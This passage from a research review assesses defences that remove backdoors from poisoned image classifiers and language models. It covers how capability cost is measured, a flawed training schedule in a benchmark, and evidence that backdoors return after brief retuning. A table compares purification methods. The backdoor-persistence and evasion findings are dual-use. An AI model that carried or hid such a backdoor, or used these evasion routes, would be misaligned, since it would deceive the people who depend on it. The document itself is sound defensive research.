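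reported cost = Q(backdoored model) − Q(backdoored model after defence)

tare = Q(twin) − Q(twin after defence)

The experiments used image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a standard test suite. Its software requires at least some poisoned data to run an attack, so most twins were trained on up to ten poisoned images, and the team accepted a twin only if its ASR was below 5%. The table shows the results for the simple patch attack in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over 11 training runs.

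| Defence | Reported cost | Tare |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 6.50 | 2.49 |

Fine-pruning lowered the clean twin's accuracy from 93.7% to 92.7%, although the backdoored model's rose slightly, from 91.6% to 91.9%. Poisoning had already lowered the backdoored model's accuracy, and fine-tuning repaired enough of that loss to outweigh the damage from pruning. Most suspect models are presumably clean, so the clean twin's loss matters more to a defender. If the chance of a backdoor is p, the expected loss is (1 − p) × the clean twin's loss + p × the backdoored model's loss. With p at 10%, fine-pruning has an expected loss of 0.92 percentage points, compared with the 0.22-point gain measured on the backdoored model alone.

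The reported loss in accuracy also depends on how well the attacker trained the model. Three of BackdoorBench's 16 attacks were meant to lower the learning rate during training, but the first reduction was due at epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never took effect. The resulting models were undertrained, and any defence that trained them further seemed to improve them. For one of these attacks, three defences raised the twin's accuracy by 1.84 points on average. When Xu, Xu and Zhu corrected the schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points. They read 48 defence papers in full and found two that based a claim of no accuracy loss on these undertrained models.

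The amount of clean data also affects how much capability a defense removes from a never-poisoned model. Fine-pruning lowered such a model's performance by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training data, and by 0.28 points with all of it. Capability losses therefore can't be compared between studies that give defenders different amounts of data.

"Accuracy preserved" may thus mean that a defence is harmless, or that its damage and its repairs cancelled out. Results on language models can mislead in the same way, because clean fine-tuning repairs some of the damage from weight-editing attacks such as BadEdit. Chen, Sun and colleagues ran *Lethe* and ProtoPurify on classifiers that had never been poisoned, but few other teams have run this control, and apparently none has run it on programming or long reasoning.

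In their one exploratory check on a language model, Xu, Xu and Zhu found that fine-tuning and fine-pruning lowered the MMLU score of backdoored Qwen2.5-7B models by 11.5 points on average. Their twins lost about 10 points, so the treatment caused most of the damage. Xu, Xu and Zhu base no claim on this result because no sensible defender would use those settings.

### Whether the backdoor comes back

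A low ASR also doesn't show that a defence has erased the backdoor. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. After applying a defence, they retrained the models for five epochs on 1,000 images, including a few with the trigger (less than 1% as many as in the original attack). A clean model learned almost nothing of the backdoor from so few examples, but models treated with adversarial neuron pruning or a strong fine-tuning defence regained an ASR of roughly 80% to 85%.

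Only training on real triggered images with correct labels kept the backdoor from returning after retuning, with the average ASR rising from 1.3% to just 2.2%. To find out why, the team averaged the weights of each treated model with those of the original backdoored model in varying proportions. The backdoor began to return in models treated with the ordinary defences once the original made up more than half of the mix, but in models trained with the real trigger it stayed off until the original's share passed 80%. The ordinary defences had apparently stopped at the first weights that gave a low ASR, which were still close to the backdoored ones.

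Retuning seems to require control of the weights, which an attacker normally loses once the defender has the model. But a user might later fine-tune a treated model on data that contains a few triggers. Min and colleagues also built an attack that adds faint, specially computed noise to triggered images without changing the weights. It raised the ASR of treated models by 66 points on average but did not work on clean models. Their own defence resisted retuning much better, but it relies on reconstructed triggers. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) repeated the retuning test on Vision Transformers. Most defences failed again, and Min and colleagues' defence held against only some of the attacks.

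No pruning, merging, resetting or distillation method has clearly passed this test on a language model. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, ran it on backdoored LoRA adapters, mainly for small Qwen2.5 models. After one epoch of training on five poisoned examples, the ASR returned to between 92% and 100% in adapters treated with fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning or several methods that project suspicious directions out of the weights. A clean model's ASR was 0% after one epoch but 100% after two, so only the ASR after the first epoch distinguishes a model whose backdoor was removed from one whose backdoor is still hidden.

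Fu and Gao's own method stayed at 0% after the first epoch. It deletes six of the eight directions in which each adapter module can change the model, so little of the adapter remains. In their setup, the defender also has the clean base model and could remove the backdoor for certain by discarding the adapter, so the method is useful only if the two remaining directions preserve the adapter's intended function.

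Among the methods that keep most of the model, OrthoPurify has come closest to preventing the backdoor from being relearned. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, fine-pruned models regained a high ASR after training on as few as 50 poisoned samples. The ASR of models treated with OrthoPurify also rose, but much more slowly. The triggers in that test were in images. Merging, module switching and distillation don't seem to have been tested this way on language models. A student trained only on a teacher's text would probably do well, since its weights never held the backdoor. A merged model might do worse, because averaging shrinks the backdoor's weight changes without deleting them.

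### Method by method

The figures below come from different models, triggers and scoring rules, so a lower ASR in one row does not mean that method is better. Many of the tests also have a benign floor well above zero.

| Method | What it needs | Typical remaining ASR | Capability cost | Compute | Most realistic test so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | Clean data | 11–62% on chat models | About 1 point on clean image models; little tested on text | Short fine-tuning run | Llama-2 chat models, 7B and 13B |
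| Head pruning (PURE, gradient) | Clean data | Near the floor for most rare-word attacks on BERT; about 31% on chat models | Under 3 points on classifiers; most programming ability on chat models | About half an hour for BERT | Five chat models, 7–9B |
| Weight pruning (Wanda) | A sample of text | About 30% | About half of programming ability | No training | The same five chat models |
| Merging | Several models for the same task | 1–11 points above the floor with about six models | About 1 point or less on classifiers; dilutes skills the partners lack | No training | Backdoored models from a public competition |
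| Module switching | At least one related model; 20–50 examples per label | 7–42% with two models | Almost none on classifiers | A few hours of search, reusable | RoBERTa-large classifiers |
| ProtoPurify | Clean base model; simulated attacks | 10–14% on classifiers; about 8% on chat models | 0.5–3 points | Costly pool, then 5–10 minutes per model | Llama3-8B chat, including a multi-turn trigger |
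| OrthoPurify | Pre-trained weights; 64 examples | 0% in the main tests | Usually small, at worst 9 points | Eight training steps, then a weight edit | 7B vision-language models, triggers in images |
| Resetting suspicious channels (Li and Kim) | About 200 examples, plus data for the pairs | 2–27%; 28–38% in another team's test | About 3 points against a clean model | 12 training runs, then a repair | 4B models, including a backdoor in generated code |
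| Partial reset (Fine-mixing) | Pre-trained weights; 64 or more examples | 12–18% on reviews; up to 89% on harder tasks | 2 points on reviews; about 10 on harder tasks | Several short fine-tuning runs | BERT classifiers |
| Distilling into a clean student | Clean student; trigger-free prompts | 0–3% from text; up to 69% from probabilities | Depends on the student | Training on thousands of answers | A publicly released backdoored Llama-2 7B |
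| Correcting with a clean teacher (W2SDefense) | Clean teacher; labelled examples | 2–33% for words and sentences; up to 47% for syntax | At most 3 points on classifiers | One LoRA run, plus a small teacher | Radiology summaries and arithmetic problems |
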